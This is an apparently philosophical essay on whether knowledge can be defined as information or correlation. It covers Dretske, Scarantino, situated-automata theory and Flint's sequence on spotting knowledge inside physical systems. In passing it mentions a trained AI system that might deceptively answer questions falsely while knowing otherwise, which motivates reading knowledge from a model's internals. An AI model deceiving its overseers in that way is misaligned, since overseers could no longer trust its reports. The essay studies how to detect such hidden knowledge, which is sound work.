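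Dretske defines knowledge as belief that information causes or sustains. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe the friend has arrived, you know it. But if any knock would have convinced you, and someone else might have been at the door, you don't know it, because the pattern that carried the information did not produce the belief. Unlike situated-automata theory, Dretske's account requires belief, so a latch can carry the information that the door is open without knowing it.

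### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske's main reason was what he called the xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. He held that information could not flow without this principle.

Suppose that a probability of 0.9 were enough for one thing to carry information about another. One latch copies the position of the door, which is open half the time, and a second latch copies the first. Each copy is right 91% of the time, with independent errors, so the first latch carries information about the door and the second carries information about the first. But the second latch matches the door only if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.91² + 0.09² ≈ 0.84, so by this standard it carries no information about the door. More accurate latches allow a longer chain before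 this happens. If each copy is right 99% of the time, the twelfth latch is the first whose probability of matching the door is below 0.9.

A threshold below 1 also allows a signal to carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. If the threshold were 90%, a signal could make it 91% likely that the door is open and 91% likely that the lamp is on, while the probability of both was as low as 82%. There is no natural place to put the threshold either. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody knows before looking that it is red. The holder of one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery doesn't know that it will lose.

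Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary published alongside the précis, accepted the calculations but denied that they were objections. We become more doubtful of a conclusion as it depends on more uncertain premises, and copying introduces errors, so we should expect information to decay. Mutual information measures this decay. In a chain of latches that each copy correctly nine times in ten, the first carries 0.53 bits about the door, the second 0.32 and the third 0.20.

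Suppes objected that Dretske's condition hardly ever holds. No Geiger counter in a real experiment is perfectly efficient, and physicists have long reported standard errors with their measurements. Dretske had said that an attendant who consults a pressure gauge knows the boiler pressure, but Suppes replied that the attendant could know at most the gauge's reading.

Even the coarser claim that the gauge carries the information that the pressure lies within some tolerance of the reading doesn't meet Dretske's requirement of a probability of exactly 1. On the usual bell-shaped model of measurement error, whatever finite tolerance we choose, there is some probability of a larger error. Dretske has to leave some errors out of the calculation to reach 1.

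### Which errors count

Dretske treats parts of the set-up as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken or break, but an engineer who calculates how much information the meter delivers assumes that it won't. Dretske calls such assumptions channel conditions and assigns zero probability to departures from them, which epistemologists call irrelevant alternatives. He compares this to calling a pocket empty, since no pocket would be empty if dust and air molecules counted as things. His later essay *Epistemology and Information* suggests taking the actual condition of the channel as given. If an instrument's new batteries work, the fact that they might have been defective doesn't reduce the information it delivers.

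This reverses the earlier conclusion about the latch that might stick. If the latch is in fact working, we hold that fixed, and a 1 carries the information that the door is open. If the latch has stuck, the channel condition has failed, and the 1 does not carry that information.

We can't hold everything fixed, however. Dretske says that you cannot know that Jimmy is home by seeing him come in if it could have been his twin, Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home so early. Yet if we held fixed the fact that Johnny was elsewhere, seeing Jimmy would be enough. Holding every actual fact fixed would give every truth a probability of 1, so we need some way to distinguish the stuck latch from the twin. Dretske concedes that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, but replies that the same is true of our ordinary concept of knowledge. That is a fair defence of his analysis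 of "knows", but the probabilities alone then don't determine who knows what. Scarantino adds that many errors are too common to ignore. When a doorbell rings, we may ignore the possibility of faulty wiring, but not of children who press the button and run away.

Another choice is how many of a channel's possible signals to count. In an example from Dretske's later essay, eight employees randomly choose one of the group for an unpleasant task and send their employer a memo with the name. The choice generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits. To protect Barbara, who is in poor health, they agree to write "Herman" if she is chosen. A memo with Herman's name therefore leaves one bit of uncertainty about who was chosen. A quarter of memos have his name, so the average loss is 0.25 bits and the channel carries 2.75 bits.

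A memo that says "Nancy" appears only when Nancy was chosen. In 1981 Dretske judged each signal separately, so he held that the employer could learn from this memo that she was chosen. But the employer would have believed a memo naming Herman just as readily, and one might think that nobody gains knowledge by trusting a source that is only sometimes trustworthy. The later essay does not choose between these views, and describes communication theory as a tool for expressing such choices after we have made them on other grounds. The sticking latch raises the same question if we count sticking as a real possibility. Its 0 is like "Nancy", since it appears only when the door is closed, and its 1 is like "Herman".

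### Settling for a raised probability

Scarantino abandons the requirement of certainty. A signal carries information about p whenever it changes the probability of p relative to some background data, and the amount is

log₂ [P(p | r) / P(p)],

with the background data understood in both probabilities. Take the latch that errs one time in ten, with the door open half the time. A 1 carries log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits in favour of an open door and log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits for a closed one, the minus sign meaning that its probability has fallen. The average, weighted by how likely each position now is, comes to 0.53 bits. Since a 0 gives the same average, this is the latch's mutual information with the door.

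A signal can raise a probability a great deal and still leave it low. If the door is open only one time in a thousand, a 1 on the same latch makes an open door about nine times as likely, which is more than 3 bits in its favour, but the door is still about 99% likely to be closed. Scarantino therefore includes both the size of the increase and the resulting probability in a signal's informational content.

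The definition fits the cases Suppes had in mind, as well as the alarm calls and facial expressions that biologists and psychologists study. It also drops the requirement that information be true. A vervet monkey's eagle alarm raises the probability of an eagle, so it carries information about an eagle even if there isn't one. Ruth Millikan, who had earlier favoured a correlational account, objected and required that the condition a sign indicates actually hold. Scarantino replies with a patient whose fever makes measles very likely and dengue very unlikely. If the patient turns out to have dengue, Millikan's rule makes the fever a sign of dengue, even though the fever is evidence against it.

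Scarantino also drops the demand that a correlation hold for a reason. If all the coins in a pocket happen to be silver, learning that a coin is in that pocket carries the information that it is silver, even though nobody could rely on the pattern continuing. The account no longer tries to reduce knowledge to information. Dretske's bag and lottery examples still count against equating knowledge with high probability, and Scarantino doesn't try to answer them.

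### A latch that is always wrong

The latch wired backwards is at 0 when the door is open and at 1 when it is closed. If the door is open half the time, this latch carries a full bit about it, just as a correctly wired latch does. Dretske makes the general point with a chess piece. We can't tell from a figure of 7 bits about the piece's location what that information is.

The two latches differ under theories of individual signals. On Dretske's definition, a 1 on the backwards latch carries the information that the door is closed. Brian Skyrms, whose proposal Scarantino discusses, describes a signal by listing how it changes the probability of each state of the source. If the open door is listed first, a 1 gives (1, −∞) on the correct latch and (−∞, 1) on the backwards latch.

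But on these theories, the backwards latch still isn't wrong in any sense. Its 1 indicates a closed door, and the door is closed. We call it wrong only because we take 1 to mean "open". An account of error therefore needs a notion of *content*, meaning what a state represents. A state's content determines when it is correct and when it is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that many philosophers think nothing can represent unless it can misrepresent. For example, someone who mistakes a newspaper blowing down the street for a cat has a state about a cat, although no cat is there.

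Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false, so it cannot by itself be the content of a belief. Shea (2018) writes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that there is still no agreement on what determines a mental state's content.

### Horses, and cows on dark nights

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that theories that derive a state's content from its causes or correlations have trouble explaining error. Suppose an animal has an internal state H, which horses cause in any light and cows cause only on dark nights. We want to say that H represents horses, and that the animal makes a mistake when a cow triggers it. But if H's content is simply the condition with which it is correlated, then H represents either a horse or a cow on a dark night, and the animal has made no mistake.

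On the strict definition, H doesn't carry the information that a horse is present, because the animal might be a cow. H guarantees only that there is a horse, or a cow on a dark night. If that is H's content, H isn't mistaken when a cow triggers it. Nor can anything else that triggers H cause a mistake, because every possible trigger is included in the content. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. The sticking latch has the same problem, since its 1 always correctly indicates that the door is open or the latch has stuck.

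Graded accounts don't remove the problem. If the content of H is the condition that H makes most probable, the disjunction beats "horse", because it is true whenever a horse is present and at other times as well. "There is an animal" does at least as well as the disjunction. If instead the content is the condition whose probability H raises by the largest factor, we can use the identity

P(p | H) / P(p) = P(H | p) / P(H).

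Every condition that always causes H gets the same score. If a horse always causes H, and so does a cow on a dark night, then "horse", "cow on a dark night" and the disjunction of the two score equally. If the animal sometimes misses a horse but never misses a cow on a dark night, "cow on a dark night" scores highest.

One reply is to make daylight a channel condition, so that during the day, but not at night, H carries the information that a horse is present. But then we need a reason to choose daylight. If H were a device for detecting cows in the dark, night would be the right condition for judging it. Neither choice follows from the probabilities, and Dretske looked for a reason in the learning that gave the state its role.

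Even a correlation without errors picks out too many conditions. Dretske notes that a sound may carry the information that the doorbell is ringing and also that someone is pressing the button. If F and G always occur together by a law of nature, no signal can carry information about one without carrying information about the other, though a person can believe one without believing the other.

### Facts with no alternatives

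So far p has been something that could be true or false. If p is instead the fact that 3 is the cube root of 27, or the law that copper conducts electricity, and no possible run violates it, the theories give opposite results.

| Criterion | Result for a fact that never varies |
|---|---|
| Truth in every compatible state | every state of every machine knows it |
| Dretske's two-part definition | no signal carries it |
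| Mutual information | no state carries any bits about it |

The first result follows from the definition in situated-automata theory. A theorem holds in every possible state, so it holds in every state compatible with any given latch value. Under this definition, the latch robot knows Fermat's Last Theorem even if its latch is jammed, and would have known it centuries before anyone found a proof.

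Nothing can share mutual information with a quantity that has only one possible value, because that quantity has zero entropy and so leaves no uncertainty to reduce. Under Dretske's definition, no signal can carry the information that a theorem is true either, because the definition requires a probability below 1 given k alone, and a theorem's probability is already 1. The philosophy blog The Informational Turn calls this defensible for logic and mathematics but troubling for facts that people had to discover, such as that water is H₂O.

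Dretske reaches the opposite conclusion from the same theory in his later essay. There, a signal is enough for knowledge of a fact if it carries at least as many bits as the fact generates. A theorem generates zero bits, and every signal carries at least zero, so even the word of Bubba, the village idiot, is enough to know that 3 is the cube root of 27.

Neither result is very useful, because neither distinguishes machines that intuitively differ. Kaelbling's circuit for wet ground works because its designer used the law that rain wets the ground. Another robot might lack both the circuit and a rain sensor. Both robots know the law by the first criterion, and neither carries any information about it by the others. The criteria can distinguish the robots only by what they know about facts that vary, such as whether the ground is wet now.

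The clause about k also matters for channel conditions, which Dretske likewise treats as facts that never vary. Suppose the probability of a stuck latch is zero. A latch value of 1 then carries the information that the door is open, which logically implies that the door isn't closed with the latch stuck at 1. But the implied fact already had a probability of 1, so the latch doesn't carry information about it. In situated-automata theory, if sticking is ruled out in the same way, the robot automatically knows that fact.

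This bears on a dispute about closure, the principle that we know whatever we know to follow from what we know. Dretske denied it. Jaeger (2004) objected that information in Dretske's sense does pass to known consequences, so his theory conflicts with his denial. The latch example suggests otherwise, provided we keep the clause. Mattingly (2023), in *The Information-Theoretic Account of Knowledge, Closure and the KK Thesis*, argues that Dretske's account of knowledge does obey closure. On Mattingly's reading, if scepticism is false, we can know a great deal about the world, but we can never know that scepticism is false.

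### Repairs and what they cost

Dretske himself dealt with the problem in 1981 by limiting the theory to perceptual knowledge of contingent facts. This restriction is consistent, but it leaves knowledge of mathematics and the laws of nature for another theory to explain.

The later essay mentions a subjective reading of probability, on which P(p) is someone's degree of confidence in p. A person may be less than certain that 3 is the cube root of 27, and what Bubba says may or may not change their confidence. But on this reading, whether someone knows a fact depends on who is judging. The standard axioms of probability also require full confidence in every logical truth, so this reading has to relax them for anyone who is unsure of a theorem.

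Dretske also considers judging Bubba by everything he might say on any topic. A calculator shows how this could work. The cube root of 27 never varies, but the question someone types in does. If there are eight equally likely questions with eight different answers, a calculator that always displays the right answer carries 3 bits of information about it. One jammed at 3 carries none, even though it is right about the cube root of 27. This approach is an improvement, but it measures competence across a set of questions that someone has to choose. If Bubba is excellent at arithmetic and hopeless about trains, he passes when we count only sums but may fail when we count all topics.

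The Informational Turn proposes changing the second half of Dretske's definition to require that p be underivable from the agent's existing information, rather than that p have a probability below 1 given k. The news that the Morning Star is the Evening Star could then be informative. But the first half still holds trivially for any necessary truth, so every signal would carry every necessary truth that the agent could not already derive. The blog also proposes that the agent must be able to infer p from the signal and k together. This blocks the problem by making information depend on the agent's ability to make inferences, a dependence that process-based accounts had set out to avoid.

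The remaining fix is to widen the set of possible environments until the fact varies. Suppose the door in one building always takes 3 seconds to close. The closing time there has zero entropy, so no robot carries information about it. If we also include a second, equally common type of building where doors take 5 seconds, a robot that times the door and stores the result carries 1 bit about the closing time, while a robot set to 3 seconds at the factory regardless of its destination carries none, even in buildings where that setting is correct. If the factory instead adjusts each robot for its destination, the setting carries 1 bit. The amount of information therefore depends on which histories we include and how likely we take each to be.

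Widening the set of environments to accommodate laws of nature can also destroy knowledge the agent had. To make the law about rain and wet ground informative, we have to include environments where rain leaves the ground dry. Kaelbling's circuit may switch on its output bit over dry ground in those environments, so on the strict definition the bit no longer carries the information that the ground is wet, even in environments like ours. We could use the wide set for questions about laws and the narrow one for questions about whether the ground is wet, but then what the robot knows depends on the question.

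A theorem is true in every possible environment, so we cannot add possible environments in which it is false. We could add impossible ones, in which the cube of 3 is not 27, but logic would not determine what else is true in them, including what the latch would read.

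## Why information alone is too common to be knowledge

In the examples so far, someone had already picked out the latch as the part of the robot to examine. But light through an open door falls on the robot's casing as well as its sensor, and slightly warms both the casing and the opposite wall. If correlation with the door is enough for knowledge, the casing and the wall also know that the door is open.

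Flint (2021) met this difficulty in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a sequence of six posts on the AI Alignment Forum, while asking what it means, "at the level of physics", for knowledge to accumulate in one region of a closed system. Suppose animals, plants and computers are moving about inside a shipping container, and someone points to a region of it and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. The problem is how to test that claim without knowing how the region encodes the knowledge, or whether it contains a computer at all.

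Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, wanted a way to tell what a trained AI system knows by looking at its internals, since a deceptive system might answer questions falsely. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might unexpectedly have learned a great deal about human psychology. Flint wanted necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge that don't treat "agent" or "computer" as basic notions. The conditions also had to imply that anything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future must accumulate knowledge. Rosenschein had an easier task, because a designer knows which parts of the machine are meant to carry signals.

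### A map that looks like its territory

Flint's first proposal is that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to resemble the whole system more closely. This would be happening if each inspection of the container found a sheet of paper whose markings matched the layout of the contents better than before. To measure resemblance, someone could pair each point on the map with a point in the territory and check whether the brightness of one helps to predict the brightness of the other.

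A computer can store the same map as a file. The file depends on the layout of the container, but the arrangement of charges in the memory chips doesn't look like the container, so a test for resemblance misses it.

The test would be too easy to pass if it allowed any pairing of memory cells with places. If half the cells hold a 1 and half the places are occupied, some pairing matches every 1 with an occupied place, whatever the file contains. As with the jammed latch, a single configuration isn't enough evidence.

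### The computer and its case

The second proposal uses mutual information, which requires many runs. Suppose a computer in the container has a camera and a program that finds a certain object and stores its location. An experimenter sets up the container repeatedly with the object in different places. If there are eight equally likely places, the location has an entropy of 3 bits, and after a successful scan the computer's state carries all 3 bits of information about the location. The experimenter can work this out from the physical configurations alone, without knowing that the container holds a computer, but would need an enormous number of runs.

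But the photons that reach the camera also strike the computer's case, where each may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. If the resulting marks differ for each of the eight places, the case also carries 3 bits, all the information there is about the location. By this measure, the computer and its case know the location equally well. Flint describes a rock orbiting the Earth. Light from the planet keeps striking it, so it acquires an enormous amount of information about human affairs, but nobody would say it knows anything about them.

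Mutual information also fails to capture gains in self-knowledge. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor seems clearly to gain knowledge. Yet the mutual information between the computer and itself equals the computer's entropy whether or not it draws the diagram.

Comparing a region with the whole system that contains it doesn't isolate knowledge. If a latch flips at random and ignores the door, learning its value still gives us one bit about the pair "latch and door", because the latch is half of the pair. One commenter suggested looking for a part of the computer that accumulates knowledge about the rest. This works for the diagram, where the mutual information between memory and processor rises. But the case next to the processor may also carry marks that depend on the processor, so the earlier counterexample still applies.

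### Counting only digital states

The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but the computer's next step depends only on whether the cell is "high" or "low". Flint calls this kind of grouping of physical configurations a *digital abstraction layer*. Someone who knows the current group and any inputs, such as camera readings, can predict the next group without knowing the physical details. DNA has a similar layer with four groups, the bases A, C, G and T, which gives two bits per base.

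Most groupings don't have this property. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule. Knowing whether each row has an even or odd number of live cells isn't enough to predict whether it will have an even or odd number at the next step.

Under the third proposal, knowledge accumulates when a region's digital states gain mutual information with the detailed physical configuration of the whole system. Flint meant this to include the genome, computer memory and the brain's synapses, and to exclude the marks on the case.

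The definition counts too much as knowledge. The detailed configuration of the whole system includes that of the region, so it determines the region's digital states. The mutual information therefore equals the entropy of those states, and a computer could increase it by filling its memory with random digits from a noisy component. We can avoid this by comparing the digital states only with what lies outside the region. We then have to treat a computer that maps its own processor as two regions, memory and processor.

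Flint's counterexample still works after that repair. A computer that records every image from a camera has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that uses the images to build a model and then discards them. Suppose a door opens and closes on a fixed weekly timetable, set by an independent coin toss for each of the 168 hours, but departs from it at random in 1% of hours. Perfect hourly readings over 52 weeks carry about 168 bits about the timetable and 706 bits about the exceptions. If a robot works out the timetable and then erases the readings, its mutual information with the door falls from about 874 bits to 168, even though it still has the timetable, which is what it needs to plan a trip through the door.

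Keeping the readings as well doesn't help either. The robot computed the timetable from them, so the total stays at 874 bits. In general, processing data without making new observations can't increase the information the data carry about their source. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a vacuum cleaner that has only recorded its sensor data from one that has also derived a sophisticated model of human psychology from them. Flint would be mildly concerned to find the first and much more concerned to find the second.

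### What happens when the environment changes

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, looked instead at how an agent behaves. In one example, a computer is searching for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At first, the computer has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it gathers observations, it commits to one position, and just before it transmits, it will succeed only if the satellite is there. Gaining knowledge has made its success depend more on the state of the world.

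Flint turned this into a test that involves "kidnapping" the agent. The tester leaves the agent in one environment for a while, then suddenly moves it to a similar one and compares its performance there with how it would have done had it been there from the start. The average loss in performance across many similar environments measures how much knowledge the agent had accumulated about the original one.

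Three go-karts illustrate the test. The first sees a right turn coming and plans for it, so if we swap in a left turn at the last moment, it takes that turn worse than it would have with warning. The second drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, so the swap makes no difference. The third drives the same way but records everything on a hard drive. The swap makes no difference to it either, so the test correctly ranks it below the kart that plans, despite all its data.

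The test can still give both false positives and false negatives. If the first course is muddy and the kart arrives on the second with mud on its tyres, it will do worse than if it had started there, even though the mud isn't knowledge. And if the kart has learned something that holds on every course, such as how its brakes respond, moving it won't make it perform worse, and it may even do better than a newcomer.

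Flint's own counterexample is a sailing ship whose crew accurately charts a coastline before the ship sinks. Nobody ever acts on the chart, so under the proposed definition there was no knowledge, yet anyone aboard would have seen knowledge accumulating. One commenter said that the ship was acquiring information and that the knowledge was lost with it. Flint agreed that this was the natural description, but pointed out that the definition rules it out, because knowledge that never existed can't be lost. A vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology would also be worrying, even if the machine never acted on it.

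Two replies to Flint offer ways to count the chart as knowledge. Charlie Steiner suggested that we call it knowledge because we expect someone nearby to be able to read a map, so a definition has to consider who might read it. John Wentworth proposed treating limits on information as constraints on choice. A medieval smith would like to work iron differently depending on its composition, but has to do the same thing in situations the smith can't tell apart. A note that gives the composition removes that constraint. Situated-automata theory similarly divides possible states into cells, but Wentworth emphasizes what the agent could do in each.

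On Wentworth's approach, the chart makes a difference as soon as the crew can consult it, even if they drown before doing so. But the hard drive also makes a difference if someone can analyse the recordings, and so do the marks on the computer case if someone has a good enough microscope. So we still have to say which readers and instruments count.

### Rocks, recorders and textbooks

The examples support a short argument:

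1. Nearly every physical object correlates with a great deal of its surroundings.
2. Few objects know anything.
3. So correlating with a fact is not sufficient for knowing it.

The argument doesn't apply to Dretske's account of knowledge, which requires belief as well as information. It does apply to situated-automata theory if we take the theory as an account of knowledge in the ordinary sense. Rosenschein and Kaelbling already attributed knowledge to single logic gates, and might have accepted attributing it to the casing too. That would be harmless for a designer, who decides which parts to ask about, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar machine doesn't have that advantage.

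Requiring strict covariation would exclude many of the unwanted examples, because something other than the object could usually have left the same marks on the case. But by the same standard, a latch that might stick doesn't let the robot know that the door is open.

Flint asks what separates an artifact with instructions for building advanced technology from an ordinary rock, or from a video camera that has travelled the cosmos recording data since the universe began. In a follow-up post, the artifact contains an explanation of spaceship design, which starts with pictures that show the reader how to decode finer print and builds up to the full theory. The camera's data probably match the universe in far more detail than the artifact does, and a sufficiently intelligent reader could derive the same theory from them.

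Predictive power doesn't distinguish knowledge from information, since a chemistry textbook left on a desk contains knowledge but makes no predictions. Adding a decoder to make predictions from the text doesn't help, because a powerful enough decoder might derive chemistry from a rock. Flint agrees that knowledge is what enables us to achieve goals despite obstacles, but thinks this restates the question.

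Flint has two objections to the alternative view that the artifact contains knowledge *for us* because we can read it. People could probably decode the recorder too, given enough time. Knowledge would also no longer be objective, so there would be no objective difference between an accurate history of a battle and a book of careless stories about it.

I don't think the second objection succeeds, because whether a book's account fits the battle doesn't depend on who reads it, although the effort needed to extract the account does. The first objection is better, but it may only show that accessibility is a matter of degree. A reader might need a month to extract the information from the artifact and centuries to extract it from the recorder. Formal measures of usable information are meant to quantify such differences.

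*ELK Thought Dump*, a later post that refers to Flint's discussion, is about how to get an AI system to report what it knows, and it involves a reader from the start. According to the post, someone who judges another agent's beliefs can compare them only with their own beliefs, not directly with reality. When a system reports in a language people understand, the post treats a high correlation between X and "the system reports X" as necessary and sufficient for trusting the reports, but warns that a correlation found in training may not last. Correlation is enough here because people have already settled what the reports mean, which nobody has done for the marks on a rock.

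### Letting rocks know a little

In the comments on Flint's opening post, duck_master rejected the premise that rocks know nothing and defended mutual information as basically the right definition of knowledge about the world. On this view, a rock does know about human affairs if its quantum state is included, but as an ordinary visible object it knows only about things like its largest cracks and, roughly, what chemicals it is made of and how they came to be. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. The answer was that an object can lack knowledge of a particular fact if nothing relates the two.

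This is consistent, but it doesn't help with the vacuum cleaner. Flint replied that the aim was to identify information that is ready for use in action, and that video recordings of people might contain all the data for a theory of human psychology without being ready for use in this way.

Another commenter accepted that an object knows about something if the two share mutual information, and tried to build a richer notion of knowledge on that definition. In this account, an object has know-how if it can take part successfully in some pattern, as a screw "knows how" to fit a threaded hole. It learns if experience increases the range of situations in which it meets some goal condition. Information is accessible, relative to that goal, if it contributes to the improvement. If an event in the night slightly rearranges a sleeper's cells but doesn't change what the sleeper can do, the cells carry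 information about the event, but that information isn't accessible.

Flint liked the idea but pointed out that it now requires a definition of a goal. This is a serious problem because if any goal is allowed, the computer case again counts as having knowledge. For example, if the goal is for the case to have a mark on the side facing the object, exposure to light makes the case meet this goal more often, so by the proposed definition the case has learned.

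### Measuring less precisely

Another commenter expected the problem to disappear with less precise measurements, because a fairly crude instrument would miss the minute marks on the case but could still detect the object's location from the computer's memory. Suppose the object's position changes the temperature of the case by a thousandth of a degree and the voltage in a memory cell from 0 to 1 volt. A thermometer that reads whole degrees will almost always miss the first change, but a voltmeter that is off by 0.2 volts will still detect the second.

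We have to choose some level of precision anyway. If an object is equally likely to be anywhere along an 8-metre line, recording its position to the nearest metre takes about 3 bits, to the nearest centimetre 9.6, and to the nearest millimetre 13. Every tenfold gain in precision adds 3.3 bits, without limit. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) deals with a related difficulty by dividing continuous states into discrete ones, and proposes a formula for comparing relative rather than absolute amounts of information flow.

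So the reply isn't ad hoc, and it does exclude the orbiting rock. But plenty of objects that know nothing carry information that anyone can see. Wallpaper fades in the sun except where a picture hung, and mud keeps a footprint. The recording camera also passes, since its files are digital. A crude test could also exclude too much. A computer that stored each bit in the state of a single electron would fail it, even though the computer's own circuits could read the bit. The relevant precision seems to be the one at which the rest of the machine responds, but that leads back to digital abstraction layers, which don't exclude the camera.

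### Marks that other influences scramble

Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, questioned whether the case carries the information at all. Other things besides light from the object affect the case, and if we don't know what they were, we may learn nothing from the marks.

Let A be 1 if the object is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. Let B stand for the other influences. Let the mark be C = A ⊕ B, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", so C is 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose that A and B are independent and each is 1 half the time.

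| A (object) | B (other influences) | C (mark) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |

In the two rows where C is 1, the object is on the left once and on the right once. The same is true of the two rows where C is 0. Seeing the mark therefore doesn't change the odds that the object is on the left, so I(A; C) = 0, even though moving the object would always have changed the mark. Cryptographers use this arrangement in the one-time pad, where C is the coded message and B is the key.

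A camera lens sends light from different directions to different parts of the sensor, while each point on a bare case receives light from all over the container. If the container's other contents vary a lot between runs, the case may carry much less information about the object than the camera does.

Complete cancellation is a special case, however. If B is 1 one time in ten, the mark matches A nine times in ten and carries 0.53 bits, the same as the unreliable latch. If B is 1 four times in ten, a single mark carries only about 0.03 bits, but a majority vote over a thousand marks with independent disturbances would almost certainly reveal the object's side.

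Even when B is uniformly random, B and C together determine A, though neither alone carries any information about it. A region that contains traces of both therefore carries the full bit. Varma also granted that for an entity with firmer expectations about the other influences, the marks would amount to accumulated knowledge, as on photographic film. How much knowledge the case counts as holding then depends on whose probabilities we use, or on which influences the experimenter lets vary from run to run.

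### Short descriptions

The remaining reply replaces probability with the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and K(x | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given r. In the comments on Flint's opening post, Chris_Leong suggested looking for the simplest way to interpret an object as representing certain facts. Building on this, Chloe Thompson proposed that the knowledge r contains about x is

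K(x) − K(x | r).

Unlike mutual information, this applies to a single configuration. It allows a map in any code, and someone could apply it to an inscription on a rock from space without knowing where the inscription came from. It also counts lucky matches, so if someone puts a dot on a map at random and it lands where the treasure is, the map contains knowledge of the treasure's location. Thompson considered this an advantage.

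Thompson soon withdrew the suggestion. The measure was supposed to capture how hard information is to use, but a short program can take impractically long to find or run. Suppose r is an encrypted map and nobody has the 128-bit key. The program that recovers the map can include the key, so K(x | r) is small, and by this measure r contains nearly the whole map. Yet a reader without the key might have to try 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Thompson also found that the expected value of the measure is close to ordinary mutual information, so averaging over cases leads back to Flint's second proposal.

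duck_master suggested that an object has actionable knowledge of a fact if it contains a representation simple enough for an agent to act on without much difficulty. Flint doubted that simplicity makes a representation actionable. A wood carving of the moon's path over many nights is a very simple representation, but it isn't actionable in the way that a textbook of Newtonian mechanics is, even when the textbook is a PDF with a much more complicated encoding. Flint also pointed out that length alone isn't enough, because a random string and a statement of the fundamental laws of physics may both have high Kolmogorov complexity, but only the laws give their reader power over the environment.

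### Flint's conclusion

Flint finished the sequence dissatisfied with all four definitions. None of the versions based on mutual information was sufficient for knowledge, but Flint still thought information was necessary, because of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If blind faith could reliably tell fast molecules from slow ones, someone could sort them and get electricity and ice cubes out of warm water, which would violate the laws of thermodynamics. This argument is persuasive for facts about molecules, but it doesn't cover theorems, because no state carries any information about them.

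In the follow-up post, Flint concluded that correspondences between internal and external states are far too common to explain what it is to have true beliefs. Flint also rejected the view that nothing general can be said about knowledge beyond success at tasks. Flint suggested that human knowledge seems to be evidence organised and compressed into a form useful for planning towards many different goals. The sequence leaves open how to recognise this organisation in a physical system without first knowing which goals it serves.

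## Does the definition explain the correlation?

Suppose someone found a definition of knowledge that included the latch robot and left out Flint's rocks and computer cases. We could then say which of the robot's states amount to knowledge of the door, but we might still have no idea why those states match the door. A short argument suggests that no definition of knowledge as correlation could tell us:

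1. For the robot to know that the door is open is for its internal state to covary with the door across the possible runs.
2. A theorist has to supply the set of possible runs before applying the definition.
3. So "the robot knows that the door is open" only restates a covariation that the set already contains.
4. Restating a covariation doesn't explain it.
5. So explaining why the robot's state matches the door takes something besides the definition.

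### How well the premises hold up

"Covary" is a little imprecise. Situated-automata theory requires only that the door never be closed when the robot's latch has its current value, and the door might also be open when the latch is at 0. Under the theory, the robot also knows every theorem, and theorems don't vary. The rest of the argument still holds if we replace "covary with" by "never occur without".

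Dretske's account fits less well, because it defines knowledge as belief that information causes or sustains. So to say that you know your friend has arrived is to say that the special pattern of knocks caused your belief. This doesn't explain why only your friend knocks in that pattern, which is due to the agreement between the two of you.

The premise about runs is accurate for Fagin and colleagues, who don't specify how a system gets from one global state to the next. The cause might be a message, a physical interaction or a random event inside a component. The 1989 paper in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's report differs in that the theorist derives the set of histories by keeping only those that obey the relevant laws. Those laws may well explain why the latch matches the door, but the definition of knowledge uses only the resulting set.

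The latch could match the door because a sensor sets the latch, because the latch drives a motor that moves the door, or because a timer operates both. If all the equipment works, the histories can be the same in all three cases, and by the definition the robot then knows whether the door is open. But the match has a different explanation in each case, so nothing that depends only on the histories can explain it.

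A larger set of runs would separate these cases if it included runs in which a visitor pushes the door by hand. With the sensor, the latch changes with the door, and the robot still knows where the door is. With the motor or the timer, the latch does not change when the visitor moves the door, and the robot no longer knows. What the robot knows is now useful evidence about the mechanism. But the mechanism still explains the knowledge, and not the other way around. The robot knows where the door is after the visitor pushes it because there is a sensor.

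It is slightly unfair to say that "the robot knows" only restates a covariation. Someone who just once sees the latch at 1 and the door open may wonder whether the match was luck. The claim that the robot knows rules out luck, because it excludes every run in which the latch is at 1 and the door is closed. Similarly, a passenger surprised that a train stops at York may learn that every train on the line stops there. This places the stop in a pattern, but the passenger could still reasonably ask why the trains stop at York.

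### Proofs and temperatures

An engineer may object that situated-automata theory does explain the correlation, because it proves that a compiled circuit keeps its states correlated with the world. But the proof relies on the designer's description of the world. Rosenschein notes that this description must leave things out, because the world isn't fully determined until someone has settled the design of the machine inside it.

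If the inputs are accurate and the description is true, the proof is a good explanation. It also shows what would go wrong with a different circuit. For example, if the wet-ground circuit had no input that turns on when the sun comes out, its bit would stay on after the first rain even once the ground had dried. So if "situated-automata theory" includes the method of construction, the theory does explain why some machines match their worlds.

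The definition of knowledge contributes little to this explanation, though. We could delete the word "knows" from the proof and every step would still be valid, because the steps are about circuit values and the weather. The proof also assumes that the inputs are accurate, and we have to explain that accuracy by the sensor's optics and electronics.

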